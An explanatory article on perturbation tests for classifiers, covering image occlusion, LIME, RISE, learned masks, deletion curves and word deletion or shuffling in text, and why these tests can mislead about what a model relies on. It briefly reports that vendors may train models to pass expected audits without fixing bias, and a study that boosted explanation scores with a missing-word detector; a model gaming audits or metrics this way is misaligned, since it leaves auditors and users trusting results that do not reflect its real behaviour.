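# Can occluding pixels or editing text show what a classifier relies on? Perturbation tests and how they mislead

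## What a perturbation test is and what it assumes

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. It might sort photographs by the animal they show, film reviews by whether the writer liked the film, or loan applicants by risk. Its output is usually a list of probabilities, one for each class, that add up to 1. These probabilities don't show which part of the input produced them, and in a large neural network nobody can work that out by reading the formula either. A perturbation test is a simple way to try to find out without examining the model's internals. The tester changes one feature, such as a patch of pixels, a word or a stated attribute like a person's age, keeps the rest of the input fixed and runs the model again. The model's sensitivity to that edit is how far the output moves.

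Write f(x) for the probability that the model gives to the class of interest when it receives the input x, and x′ for the edited input. Then:

sensitivity = f(x) − f(x′)

The difference is positive if the probability fell after the edit and negative if it rose. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that most methods in their survey are designed to divide this difference among the features. Feature attribution gives each feature a score that is meant to state its contribution to one prediction. Some testers ignore the sign and use only the size of the change. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of models that forecast Earth-system variables, does this and expresses the result in standard deviations of the variable being forecast.

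The rest of the argument uses an invented example. Given a photograph of a dog with its owner, a classifier assigns "dog" a probability of 0.92. The tester hides the dog's snout under a grey square, and the probability drops to 0.40. When the tester uncovers the snout and hides the owner instead, the probability is 0.90. The sensitivities are therefore 0.52 and 0.02. The obvious reading, that the classifier recognises dogs by their snouts and ignores people, may well be right, but these numbers alone don't establish either part of it.

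Occlusion, which hides part of an image, is one of many explanation methods based on removing features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 published methods all simulate the removal of features, and differ in how they remove them, which model behaviour they measure and how they summarise the results. In the dog example, the tester covers features with a grey square, measures the probability of "dog" and summarises the effect of removing one feature at a time. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out that most models need all their features to make a prediction, so a tester can't simply withhold one. The tester has to put a replacement value where the snout was, and the model will process it like any other pixels.

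A developer might run one of these tests to find out why a classifier gave a wrong answer. If the probability had fallen to 0.40 when the *owner* disappeared, the developer would have reason to suspect a shortcut, perhaps because most dogs in the training photographs were on a lead held by a person. *FORTE* (2026) describes a routine version of the test at Pinterest, where engineers destroy the signal in each input of a recommender system and measure how much the system's quality falls, partly to decide which inputs to retire.

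*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) gives the example of auditing a bank's model that rates loan applicants. The ratings should not depend on the applicant's gender, so low sensitivity to gender counts as a pass. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) examined COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. They could not run COMPAS itself, so they scrambled the race and sex inputs to substitute models that predicted its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores.

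### Sensitivity and reliance

The bank's auditor and the dog classifier's developer both want to know about reliance, which is how the model uses a feature to produce its output on ordinary inputs. Their tests instead measure sensitivity, which is how much the output changes between an original input and an altered version they made themselves.

The published vocabulary obscures the difference between sensitivity and reliance. Fisher and colleagues use the term "model reliance" for the model's average error after one input variable has been scrambled across the dataset, divided by its average error before. A value of 2 means that the average error doubles, and a value of 1 means that it stays the same. This ratio measures sensitivity, averaged over many examples and expressed in errors instead of probabilities. Treating it as reliance in the sense above requires an inference that still needs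 defending.

In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) constructed a simple example in which that inference fails. They simulated 10,000 observations with five features. Two of these, x1 and x2, were almost identical, and neither was related to the quantity to be predicted. A linear model trained on part of the data nevertheless contained the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2. On ordinary data the two halves cancel, so the term adds almost nothing to any prediction. They then shuffled the values of x1 among the observations. If x1 and x2 both equal 1 for some observation and the shuffle replaces x1 with −1, the term changes from 0 to −0.72. The model's errors grew, and both x1 and x2 scored as important on the test.

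The model does use x1 in the sense that x1 has a nonzero coefficient in its formula. But the test gives the wrong answer to a tester who wants to know whether x1 affects the model's predictions on real data. This is why the definition of reliance needs the words "on ordinary inputs".

Sensitivity can also be close to zero for a feature the model uses. If the dog classifier uses both snout and ears, and either is enough on its own, hiding the snout may leave the probability at 0.91.

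### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People use "feature importance" to mean three different things: what information the model uses on ordinary inputs, what the model would do if that information were absent, and what information the data contain. A method that works for measuring one can give badly wrong results for another.

*LUCID* (2026) compares three common procedures. Permutation importance replaces the feature with a value drawn at random from the whole dataset, regardless of the other features. For the dog classifier, this would mean pasting in the corresponding patch from a random photograph. The conditional version draws a value that fits the other features, which would mean pasting in a patch that plausibly belongs to this dog. Leave-one-covariate-out importance fits a new model without the feature and compares its predictions with those of the full model. Here, that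 would mean training a new classifier on photographs in which no snout is visible.

Training a fresh classifier without a feature is the most thorough way to make its information absent, but Fisher and colleagues object that comparing two models cannot measure how much either relies on the feature. They prefer to call the result the reliance of the training *algorithm*. A classifier that had never seen a snout might learn to use ears and reach 0.91 on the photograph where the original, with a grey square over the snout, scored 0.40. This would show that the task can be done without snouts, even though the original classifier depends on them. For an engineer who wants to delete an input and retrain, it matters more whether the task can be done without that input. However, *FORTE* rejects retraining once per feature as impractical for a check that runs daily. Pinterest's engineers instead overwrite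 or shuffle the existing model's inputs, and validate an actual removal with a live A/B test.

Even without retraining, "absent" is ambiguous. A photograph of a dog facing away from the camera shows no snout, and the classifier was presumably trained on thousands like it. The model could give quite different probabilities to that photograph and to one with a grey square where the snout should be.

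What the data contain differs even more from what the model uses. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) distinguishes importance through predictiveness from importance through effect on the model's output. Ewald and colleagues give an example with two independent coin tosses, where the task is to predict whether the coins differ. Neither coin alone carries any information about the outcome, but a perfect model needs both, and scrambling one of them reduces it to guessing.

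The reverse case comes from medicine. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then computed Shapley values, which attribute a prediction to features by averaging what each feature adds over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. One version, which breaks the statistical ties between features, gave body mass index no credit. The other, which uses the known features to estimate the unknown ones, gave it some credit because it correlates with features in the model. Editing a person's body mass index could not have changed the model's output, because the model does not take it as an input.

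Chen and colleagues tried both versions on two problems and don't conclude that the second is broken. When hypothetical loan applicants changed the highest-ranked features, their predicted risk of default fell much more if the ranking came from the version that breaks the ties. The version that respects the ties did better at finding the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated response to a drug. The results differ because the applicant needs to know about the bank's model, while the biologist needs to know about the disease.

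Researchers often train a probe, a small auxiliary classifier, to read a concept off a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but it may not drive the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) therefore records both how far the probe's reading shifts and how often the model's true-or-false answer flips after each internal edit.

### From a change in output to a claim about use

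Covert and colleagues trace the reasoning behind all removal tests to the method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in the nineteenth century. If two cases are alike in every respect but one, and an effect occurs in only one of them, then that difference is at least part of the cause. The inference depends on the cases being otherwise alike. In a perturbation test, the tester constructs the second case, and so has to argue that it differs from the first in the intended respect and in no other that matters.

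After perturbing a feature, a tester concludes that the model uses it if the output changed and does not use it if the output stayed the same. These two inferences depend on five premises in total, but each depends on a different set.

| Premise | Needed for "changed, so used" | Needed for "unchanged, so not used" |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changes the feature and nothing else | yes | yes |
| The model handles the edited input as it handles ordinary ones | yes | yes |
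| No other feature supplies the same evidence | no | yes |
| The model does not compensate for what the edit removed | no | yes |
| The model does not respond to being tested | yes | yes |

If the grey square also covered the dog's collar, hiding the collar may account for part of the fall from 0.92 to 0.40. The square also adds four hard edges, which image classifiers can detect.

Even a clean edit may leave the input out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the model may behave differently on such inputs than on ordinary ones. This was the problem with 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows formally that when shuffling produces combinations of values that never occur in the data, a proof that the model predicts well on the data does not cover the shuffled inputs without an extra assumption.

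Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found something similar inside a language model. Earlier researchers had identified an internal variable that is active on names the model does not recognise, and had shown that artificially raising it makes the model decline to answer. Che and Li reproduced that effect, but when they set the variable to values it takes on natural inputs, the model's behaviour barely changed. The large effect appeared only beyond the natural range, so it was poor evidence that this variable normally causes the model to decline questions.

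Duplicate evidence and compensation do not threaten the step from "changed" to "used". Both tend to hold the output steady. If the ears backed up the snout, or if the network leaned harder on the fur once the snout had gone, then 0.52 probably understates the snout's part in the original prediction, but neither could have produced the fall. (Two nearly identical features did produce a spurious change in the linear model above. They could do so only because the shuffle created pairs of values that never occur together in ordinary data.)

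The 0.02 drop from covering the owner is harder to interpret, because the classifier could still rely on the owner. The grey shape may have left the lead and a shadow visible, so that the feature was never fully removed, or it may have added something that pushed the probability back up. A classifier that defaults to "dog" whenever an input looks strange would also give a steady output. A second person in the background could provide the same evidence as the owner. The network may also compensate by giving more weight to parts of the picture that hardly counted while the owner was visible. Unlike duplicate evidence, which is in the input, compensation is a change in how the model processes the edited picture.

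A dog classifier probably doesn't respond to being tested, but this is more plausible for a model whose maker benefits if it passes. Cyberey and colleagues warn that vendors may train a model to do well on the tests they expect without fixing the underlying problem. In four simulated decision tasks, they also found that editing a model's internal representation of gender or race indicated substantial dependence on those attributes, even where editing the text had suggested little or none.

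A result of "unchanged" means only that any change was too small to detect with this test and this number of inputs.

A null result, in which a test detects no change in output, is weaker evidence than a detected change. Che and Li say that when a component inside a network is removed, an effect is sufficient but not necessary evidence that the network uses it, because other components may carry the same information. For every method Ewald and colleagues list, concluding that a feature has no association with the outcome from a zero score requires stricter assumptions than concluding that it has one from a non-zero score. With permutation importance, a non-zero score implies an association if the feature is independent of the other features once the outcome is known. For a zero score to imply no association, the feature must also be independent of the other features without conditioning on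 the outcome, and the model must be the best possible one under a particular measure of error.

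## Hiding parts of an image

In the dog example, the tester already suspected two features, the snout and the owner. A tester who doesn't suspect any particular feature can hide each part of the photograph in turn and see when the probability falls. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this to find out whether their classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They trained the classifier on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes that several of the later studies also use.

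### The sliding grey square

The tester first runs the model on the untouched image and notes the probability of the class of interest. Next, the tester puts a grey square over the top left corner and runs the model again. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the square's route: left to right and top to bottom, in steps of a fixed width known as the stride. Each position gives one number:

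H(i, j) = f(x) − f(x_ij)

Here x_ij is the image with the square's top left corner at row i and column j. The numbers form a heat map of the image. Zeiler and Fergus plotted f(x_ij) itself, so low values mark the important places in their maps.

One of their three published examples shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. A second map shows the most probable class for each position of the square. When the square hid the face but not the ball, that class was "tennis ball".

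Zeiler and Fergus also examined the network's internal activity for a photograph of a car. The strongest pattern detector in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. Someone who looked only at the internal activity would have picked the lettering. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network is sensitive to local structure and doesn't just use the broad scene. The maps support this for the three photographs, but three are too few to show how often it holds.

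The number of model runs depends on the patch's side length, k, and the stride, s, both in pixels. A square image 224 pixels wide has (224 − k)/s + 1 patch positions along each side, rounded down, and the total is the square of that number. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) compared several methods, using a 64-pixel square and a stride of 8 for the sliding patch. That makes 21 positions per side and 441 in all, plus one run for the untouched image. A stride of 4 would need 1,681 positions, and a stride of 1 would need 25,921.

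A smaller stride only places the readings closer together, but a different patch size changes what each reading measures. A 64-pixel square hides 8% of the image, enough to cover a snout and a collar together, while a 10-pixel square hides 0.2%.

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, tested patches from a single pixel upwards on AlexNet, an early image classifier. Removing one pixel had a measurable effect, which they had not expected, but at that size they found it hard to interpret which pixels counted for the class and which against it. Larger patches gave smoother maps, and very large ones gave blurred maps. They settled on a patch size of 10 pixels. The maps from large patches were not simply averages of the maps from small ones, so changing the patch size may change the finding as well as the level of detail.

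### Other ways to remove, measure and summarise

Later methods differ from the sliding square in one or more of the three choices Covert and colleagues describe: how to remove parts of the image, which output to analyse, and how to summarise the results.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, changed the summary. In their method, LIME, an algorithm first cuts the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The tester greys out a random subset of them, runs the model and repeats this many times. For each run, the tester records the probability and a list of ones and zeros, where z_j is 1 if superpixel j was visible. The tester then fits a linear formula to these records:

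f ≈ w_0 + w_1·z_1 + … + w_d·z_d

Runs that left most of the image intact count for more in the fit. The coefficient w_j is the attribution of superpixel j, and a preliminary step keeps only a few superpixels so that the result is easy to read. In one example, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32 for a photograph of an acoustic guitar. The superpixels with the largest coefficients were on the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. A linear formula may fit poorly, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring its error on the sampled images and reporting it with the map.

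RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues propose, needs neither superpixels nor a fit. The tester fills a 7 by 7 grid with ones and zeros at random, enlarges it smoothly to cover the image, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it. Some areas go black and others fade. After N such masks, pixel u has the score:

S(u) = [f(x·M_1)·M_1(u) + … + f(x·M_N)·M_N(u)] / (N·E[M])

M_i(u) is the share of pixel u's brightness that mask i lets through, and E[M] is the average of that share over all masks. The score is the average probability over the masks that left u visible. A pixel with no effect on the probability scores the average probability over all masks, not zero, so only the differences between pixels' scores are meaningful.

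Petsiuk and colleagues enlarge the grid smoothly for two reasons. If each pixel were masked independently, tiny changes in pixel values could change the output sharply, and there would be far too many possible masks to sample well. In a photograph of several sheep, their maps showed that a network had recognised only the white ones as sheep and that its "cow" prediction came from the black sheep.

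Zintgraf and colleagues kept the sliding patch but changed what fills it. Their method, prediction difference analysis, draws plausible content from a statistical model that predicts a small area from the pixels around it. They average the classifier's probabilities over ten fillings per patch, which approximates its prediction when the patch's contents are unknown. A patch scores high only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from the surrounding pixels. When they filled patches with pieces of other photographs instead, the map for a saxophone also marked pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

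They also replaced the difference in probability with the weight of evidence, which is log₂ of the odds before the edit minus log₂ of the odds after it, where the odds are p/(1 − p). In the dog example, hiding the snout scores 4.1 and hiding the owner scores 0.35. The two scales can disagree when the classifier's probability is very close to 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is a difference in probability of only 0.009, but its weight of evidence is 3.3, not far below the snout's 4.1.

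A tester can also analyse the network's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. A probability can fall because the class lost evidence or because another class gained some, whereas a raw score reflects only the evidence for its own class. For a photograph of an elephant, Zintgraf and colleagues found that the raw scores of the top three classes, all kinds of elephant, gave similar maps. The ears stood out in the maps for the final probabilities, because they distinguish one kind from the other two.

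With LIME, RISE and the sliding patch, the tester decides in advance which masks to try or draws them at random. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the mask. Their mask m gives each pixel a value between 0, fully blurred, and 1, untouched. The search minimises:

λ·(sum over all pixels of 1 − m(u)) + f(x blurred according to m)

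The first term penalises every pixel deleted and the second penalises any class probability that remains, so the search tends towards a small region whose blurring brings that probability close to zero. Fong and Vedaldi call this the deletion game. Their preservation game looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the class. The search takes 300 steps, and each uses the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, so the tester needs access to the network's internals. An unconstrained search can find odd patterns that fool the network without hiding the object, so they penalise ragged masks and jitter the masks slightly.

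Learned masks also allow checks across many images. Fong and Vedaldi used 3,558 photographs, from 76 animal classes, in which other researchers had marked the eyes and feet. In every class, the masks on average covered the eyes more strongly than the feet. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes the need to balance the two terms. It fixes the area of the mask, finds the mask of that area that gives the highest output, and then looks for the smallest area at which the output reaches a set level.

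All five methods analyse a prediction for a single image. They differ greatly in cost.

| Method | Put in place of hidden pixels | Summary of the effects | Model runs for one 224 by 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | grey | one region at a time | 441, with a 64-pixel patch and a stride of 8 |
| LIME | grey | coefficients of a linear fit | 1,000 in Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison |
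| RISE | black | average output when the pixel is visible | 4,000 or 8,000, depending on the network |
| Prediction difference analysis | ten plausible fillings | one region at a time, averaged over overlapping patches | about 462,000, with a 10-pixel patch and a stride of 1 |
| Learned masks | blur | smallest region that removes the class | 300, each with a gradient |

Prediction difference analysis took Zintgraf and colleagues between 20 and 70 minutes per image on average, depending on the network.

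Different choices often produce different maps. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features in the same order.

### Scoring a map by deleting and inserting pixels

When maps disagree, Petsiuk and colleagues choose between them by testing each one on the classifier itself. Outlines drawn by people can't show which map is right, because a classifier may well recognise a car by the road. For a deletion curve, they blacken the pixels a few at a time, starting with those scored highest on the map, and plot the class probability against the fraction removed. If those pixels matter to the classifier, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. For an insertion curve, they start from a blurred copy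 of the image and restore the pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a large area.

Suppose the tester removes pixels from the dog photograph in the order given by one map, and the probabilities are 0.92, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 after removing none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of them. The area under the deletion curve is 0.23. With another map, the probabilities are 0.92, 0.88, 0.70, 0.35 and 0.02, and the area is 0.60. Its smaller area makes the first map better by this measure. On ImageNet photographs and the ResNet50 network, Petsiuk and colleagues measured average deletion areas of 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.142 for the sliding square. The insertion areas were 0.727, 0.694 and 0.662, which rank the methods in the same order.

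This evaluation is partly circular, because RISE builds its map by blackening pixels and the deletion curve tests the map the same way. A map that accurately records how the network reacts to black areas will score well even if that reaction has nothing to do with how the network classifies ordinary photographs.

Petsiuk and colleagues discuss the artefacts caused by particular replacement values. They start their insertion curves from a blurred image because a classifier might classify an oval region restored onto a plain canvas as a balloon. They rejected blur for deletion because a good classifier can usually fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

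Researchers still use both curves. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) apply them to masks from a network that learns alongside a classifier. They replace the masked pixels with random noise that has the same mean and spread as the image, and train the classifier on both the masked and full versions. They report accuracy close to that of an ordinary classifier on five tasks.

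Because its training included masked images, the classifier is less likely to respond oddly to them. But the test results then apply to a classifier that has learned to classify images from the visible region alone. A hospital would learn little from them about the classifier it already runs.

### Shortcuts in a model and in a dataset

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier they had deliberately made bad. They hand-picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from the Inception network. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

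They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. Ten students said they trusted the classifier, and 12 named snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 named the snow.

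LIME ran on the classifier after it was trained. However, Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the shortcut themselves and confirmed it on the 60 photographs, so the experiment shows that explanations can help people notice such a shortcut. It gives little evidence of how often LIME would reveal one that nobody had planned. All the students looked at the photographs twice, and some might have thought of the snow the second time even without an explanation.

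Fong and Vedaldi found a shortcut that they had not planted. In a photograph that the GoogLeNet classifier labelled "chocolate sauce", their learned mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. They perturbed each object by hand, and hiding the spoon lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" more than hiding the jar did. They looked through some of ImageNet's photographs of chocolate sauce and thought that spoons were more common in them than jars. This is also evidence about a trained model, though from a single image.

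*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, by Maguolo and Nanni (2020), used black squares for a different purpose. Early in the pandemic, many groups reported high accuracy for networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Most of these groups had taken all their COVID-19 scans from one public repository and their other scans from elsewhere, so a network could do well just by recognising where a scan came from.

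Maguolo and Nanni combined the 144 frontal scans in that repository with scans from three larger collections. They resized each scan to 360 pixels on its shorter side and blacked out a central square, up to 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs. Then they trained AlexNet on the blacked-out scans to predict which collection each came from.

They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that the network, when scoring scans for membership of one collection, gives a random scan from that collection a higher score than a random scan from another. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Even with the largest square, which left almost no lung visible, the AUC ranged from 0.928 to 0.999, depending on the pair of collections.

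This experiment tested what information a dataset contains. AlexNet learned to use the borders because it had little else. A COVID-19 classifier trained on whole scans could have used the lungs, the borders or both. In their abstract, Maguolo and Nanni go further and deduce that the networks are learning patterns unrelated to the disease. Their result shows that the networks *could* have done so, and that high accuracy on this kind of data is no evidence that they didn't. To test a published classifier, a researcher would have to black out the lungs in its input, without retraining it, and see whether its diagnoses stayed the same.

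Maguolo and Nanni also tried a protocol in which recognising the source of a scan should help less. They trained the network to separate COVID-19 scans from two of the other collections, then tested it on unseen COVID-19 scans and the remaining collection. The AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68.

Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, did the opposite, using software to pick out the lungs before classification. They used more than 79,500 X-rays, over 8,500 of them from COVID-19 cases. The network correctly identified 87.4% of cases on average across the classes. This set-up performed worst of the three they tried, but they considered it the most explainable. The lungs therefore seem to contain usable evidence too. But these images also came from several sources, and a cue such as contrast, which Maguolo and Nanni suspected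 in one of their collections, would appear in the lungs as well as the borders.

### What the size of the patch can hide

Suppose a classifier recognises a dog if it sees at least one eye, and the eyes are 80 pixels apart. A 64-pixel patch never covers both, so the map stays blank over the eyes even though the classifier relies on them. A patch large enough to cover both eyes would also cover much of the face, and the tester couldn't tell which part of the face mattered. Hiding two patches at a time would show which parts mattered, but the tester would have to try 97,020 pairs of positions instead of 441 single positions.

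Ribeiro and colleagues found the same problem with product reviews. They trained classifiers that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. For decision trees, a procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse than LIME at finding those words, because removing a single word often didn't change the prediction.

Random masks sometimes hide both eyes. If each mask hides each eye with a probability of one half, independently, about a quarter of the masks hide both. The difference in average output between masks that show an eye and masks that hide it then shows that the eye matters, but not whether the classifier needs both eyes. Let the output be 1 if the classifier recognises the dog and 0 otherwise. If one eye is enough, the average output is 1 over the masks that show the left eye and 0.5 over those that hide it. If the classifier needs both eyes, the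 averages are 0.5 and 0. The difference is 0.5 in both cases, so a linear fit that weights all runs equally gives the eyes the same coefficients. The sliding patch distinguishes the two cases, because hiding one eye changes the output by 0 if one is enough and by 1 if the classifier needs both.

A coarse stride can also make a single region disappear from the map. If the tester lays 32-pixel patches edge to edge, a 32-pixel snout may fall across the corner where four of them meet. Each patch then hides a quarter of the snout, and if the classifier can still recognize the animal from the other three quarters, no patch has any effect. Overlapping patches solve this if they are large enough. Away from the edges of the image, a patch at least w + s − 1 pixels wide, moved with a stride of s, will completely cover a feature of width w at some position. With a stride of 8, a 40-pixel patch is enough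 for the snout and requires 576 positions. Superpixels can also split a feature because they group similar pixels, so a black nose may end up in a different region from the brown muzzle around it.

Hiding one region of an image can't remove a feature that spans the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Whichever region the tester hides, the rest of the photograph is still sepia.

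## Deleting and rewriting words

A tester who hides part of a photograph has to replace it with other pixels, but a tester working with text can delete a word and close the gap. The result may not be a sentence anyone would write. The tester can instead rewrite the text to change its meaning while keeping it natural. A program can easily delete each word of a document in turn, whereas rewriting usually takes a person or a language model. However, rewriting lets the tester decide in advance how the classifier's output should change.

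### Removing the important words, or everything else

The simplest deletion test, leave-one-out, removes one word at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways to remove a word: cutting it out, replacing it with a mask token (a placeholder symbol), setting its numerical representation to zero, stopping the network from attending to it, and averaging the predictions over plausible substitutes. When the same words were removed from film review sentences, the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, was up to 10.45 points lower with zeros than with mask tokens. Mask tokens may also be unfamiliar to a classifier, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that they are neutral.

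To test a whole explanation, the tester removes several words at once. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark built from seven text datasets, defines two measures. Let r be the words that the explanation picks out as important:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is high if the classifier loses confidence when the chosen words are removed. Sufficiency, confusingly, is *low* if those words are enough by themselves, and some researchers reverse its sign.

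*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a short review: "I like this movie. The acting is great." The classifier's probability for "positive" falls from 0.7 to 0.4 when the words in the explanation are removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. Suppose those words are "like" and "great", and the classifier gives a probability of 0.65 when it sees only them. Sufficiency is then 0.05. In a longer review with ten words of praise, two of them might be sufficient even if removing them changed nothing.

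Deleting almost any words can disturb a classifier, so *ERASER* also reports scores for words chosen at random. In one dataset of sentence pairs, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.437 on average, against 0.081 for random words. Attention weights, which a network uses when it combines words, did worse. Keeping only the words with the largest weights lowered the probability by 0.583, while keeping random words lowered it by 0.487. *ERASER* calls it an open question how best to measure whether an explanation matches what drove a prediction.

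Both measures can also improve without any improvement in the explanations. Hsia and colleagues added a second network to a film-review classifier to detect whether words were missing. The combined system sent complete reviews to the original classifier and gave reviews with missing words whatever probability produced the best score. Comprehensiveness for one set of explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, with no change in performance on complete reviews. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the added network, while words chosen by LIME scored 0.38 without it.

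### Confident answers from leftover words

Leave-one-out highlights the words whose removal matters most. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used input reduction, which instead removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats this for as long as the model's answer stays the same.

"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" removes words from the questions in SQuAD, a reading test in which the model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph, but leaves the paragraphs unchanged. One model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with "Colorado Springs experiments". It gave the same answer when the question was cut to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

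Many other inputs shrank almost as far. SQuAD questions were cut to an average of 2.27 words. In SNLI, a model reads a sentence called the premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The hypotheses shrank to an average of 1.50 words. People did much worse on SQuAD when given the reduced questions, and their score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.58 to 31.72.

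Input reduction only keeps deletions that leave the answer unchanged, so the method itself ensures that the answer stays the same. The finding is how few words the model needs to give that answer. This doesn't show that the model answers the full Tesla question by reading "did". The paragraph containing the answer was left intact, and a model with no usable question might simply choose the phrase that looks most like an answer.

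In another example, the paragraph says where the Panthers and the Broncos practised, and the question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The first word removed from the question was "Broncos". Without it nobody could tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a fault in the model, since leave-one-out correctly measures the small effect of removing "Broncos". But they also found that a word's importance score could change abruptly as other words were removed. In a question about free advertising, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next.

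Hase and colleagues searched directly for words that keep the model's confidence high. On reports of medical trials, they kept between 5% and 50% of the text. Their classifiers were on average 20.76 percentage points more confident in their original answer when given only the selected words than when given the whole report. High confidence on a fragment is therefore weak evidence that the fragment contains what the model normally uses.

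Feng and colleagues think the models are overconfident because they were never trained to give low confidence on nonsense. They trained the models further to spread their probabilities more evenly on reduced inputs. The shortest SQuAD questions that still produced the same answer then averaged 4.97 words, while accuracy on normal questions went from 77.41% to 78.03%. So a model's behaviour on fragments can change a lot while its accuracy on ordinary text stays about the same.

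### Shuffled sentences

Shuffling the words of a sentence is meant to remove only their order. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tried it on classifiers built from BERT and two similar models, using tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. They selected examples that the classifiers got right, balanced the classes so that guessing would score 50%, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. A classifier that labelled "the film's performances are thrilling" positive also labelled "'s thrilling film are performances the" positive.

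On five of the six tasks with two possible answers, between 75% and 90% of the correct predictions stayed correct. On the sixth, CoLA, the classifier has to label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and accuracy fell to 50.69%. So these models do respond to word order when the task requires it.

The other results look less extreme when compared with 50%, the score for guessing. On RTE, another task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 100% to 75.69%. That is about half of the way to 50%, so the RTE classifiers can hardly be insensitive to word order. On a task about matching questions to answers, accuracy fell only about a fifth of the way.

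In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) report that for 98.7% of the examples in MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, the model gave the correct label to at least one of 100 shuffles. Its accuracy on the unshuffled examples was only 90.6%. But an example can easily pass this test by chance. If each shuffle had an independent 5% chance of getting the correct label, 99.4% of examples would pass. Sinha and colleagues note that this measure approaches 100% as the number of shuffles grows, and they also use a stricter one that requires more than a third of the shuffles to succeed.

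*Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) lists three possible explanations for steady results under shuffling. One is about the model, which may not rely much on word order. The other two are that the task doesn't need word order, or that shuffling doesn't destroy the part of it that matters.

Pham and colleagues found some support for the first explanation. In the film-review task, the sentiment of one prominent word predicted the label of the whole sentence at least 60% of the time. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) supports the third explanation. Shuffling lowered performance on nearly all GLUE tasks, but the drop was small or absent once a language model had guessed the original order from the words alone. A classifier might therefore partly reconstruct the order of a shuffled sentence and still use it, much as a person could with "bone", "dog", "ate", "the" and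 "the". Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found information about natural word order even in language models that had been trained on shuffled text.

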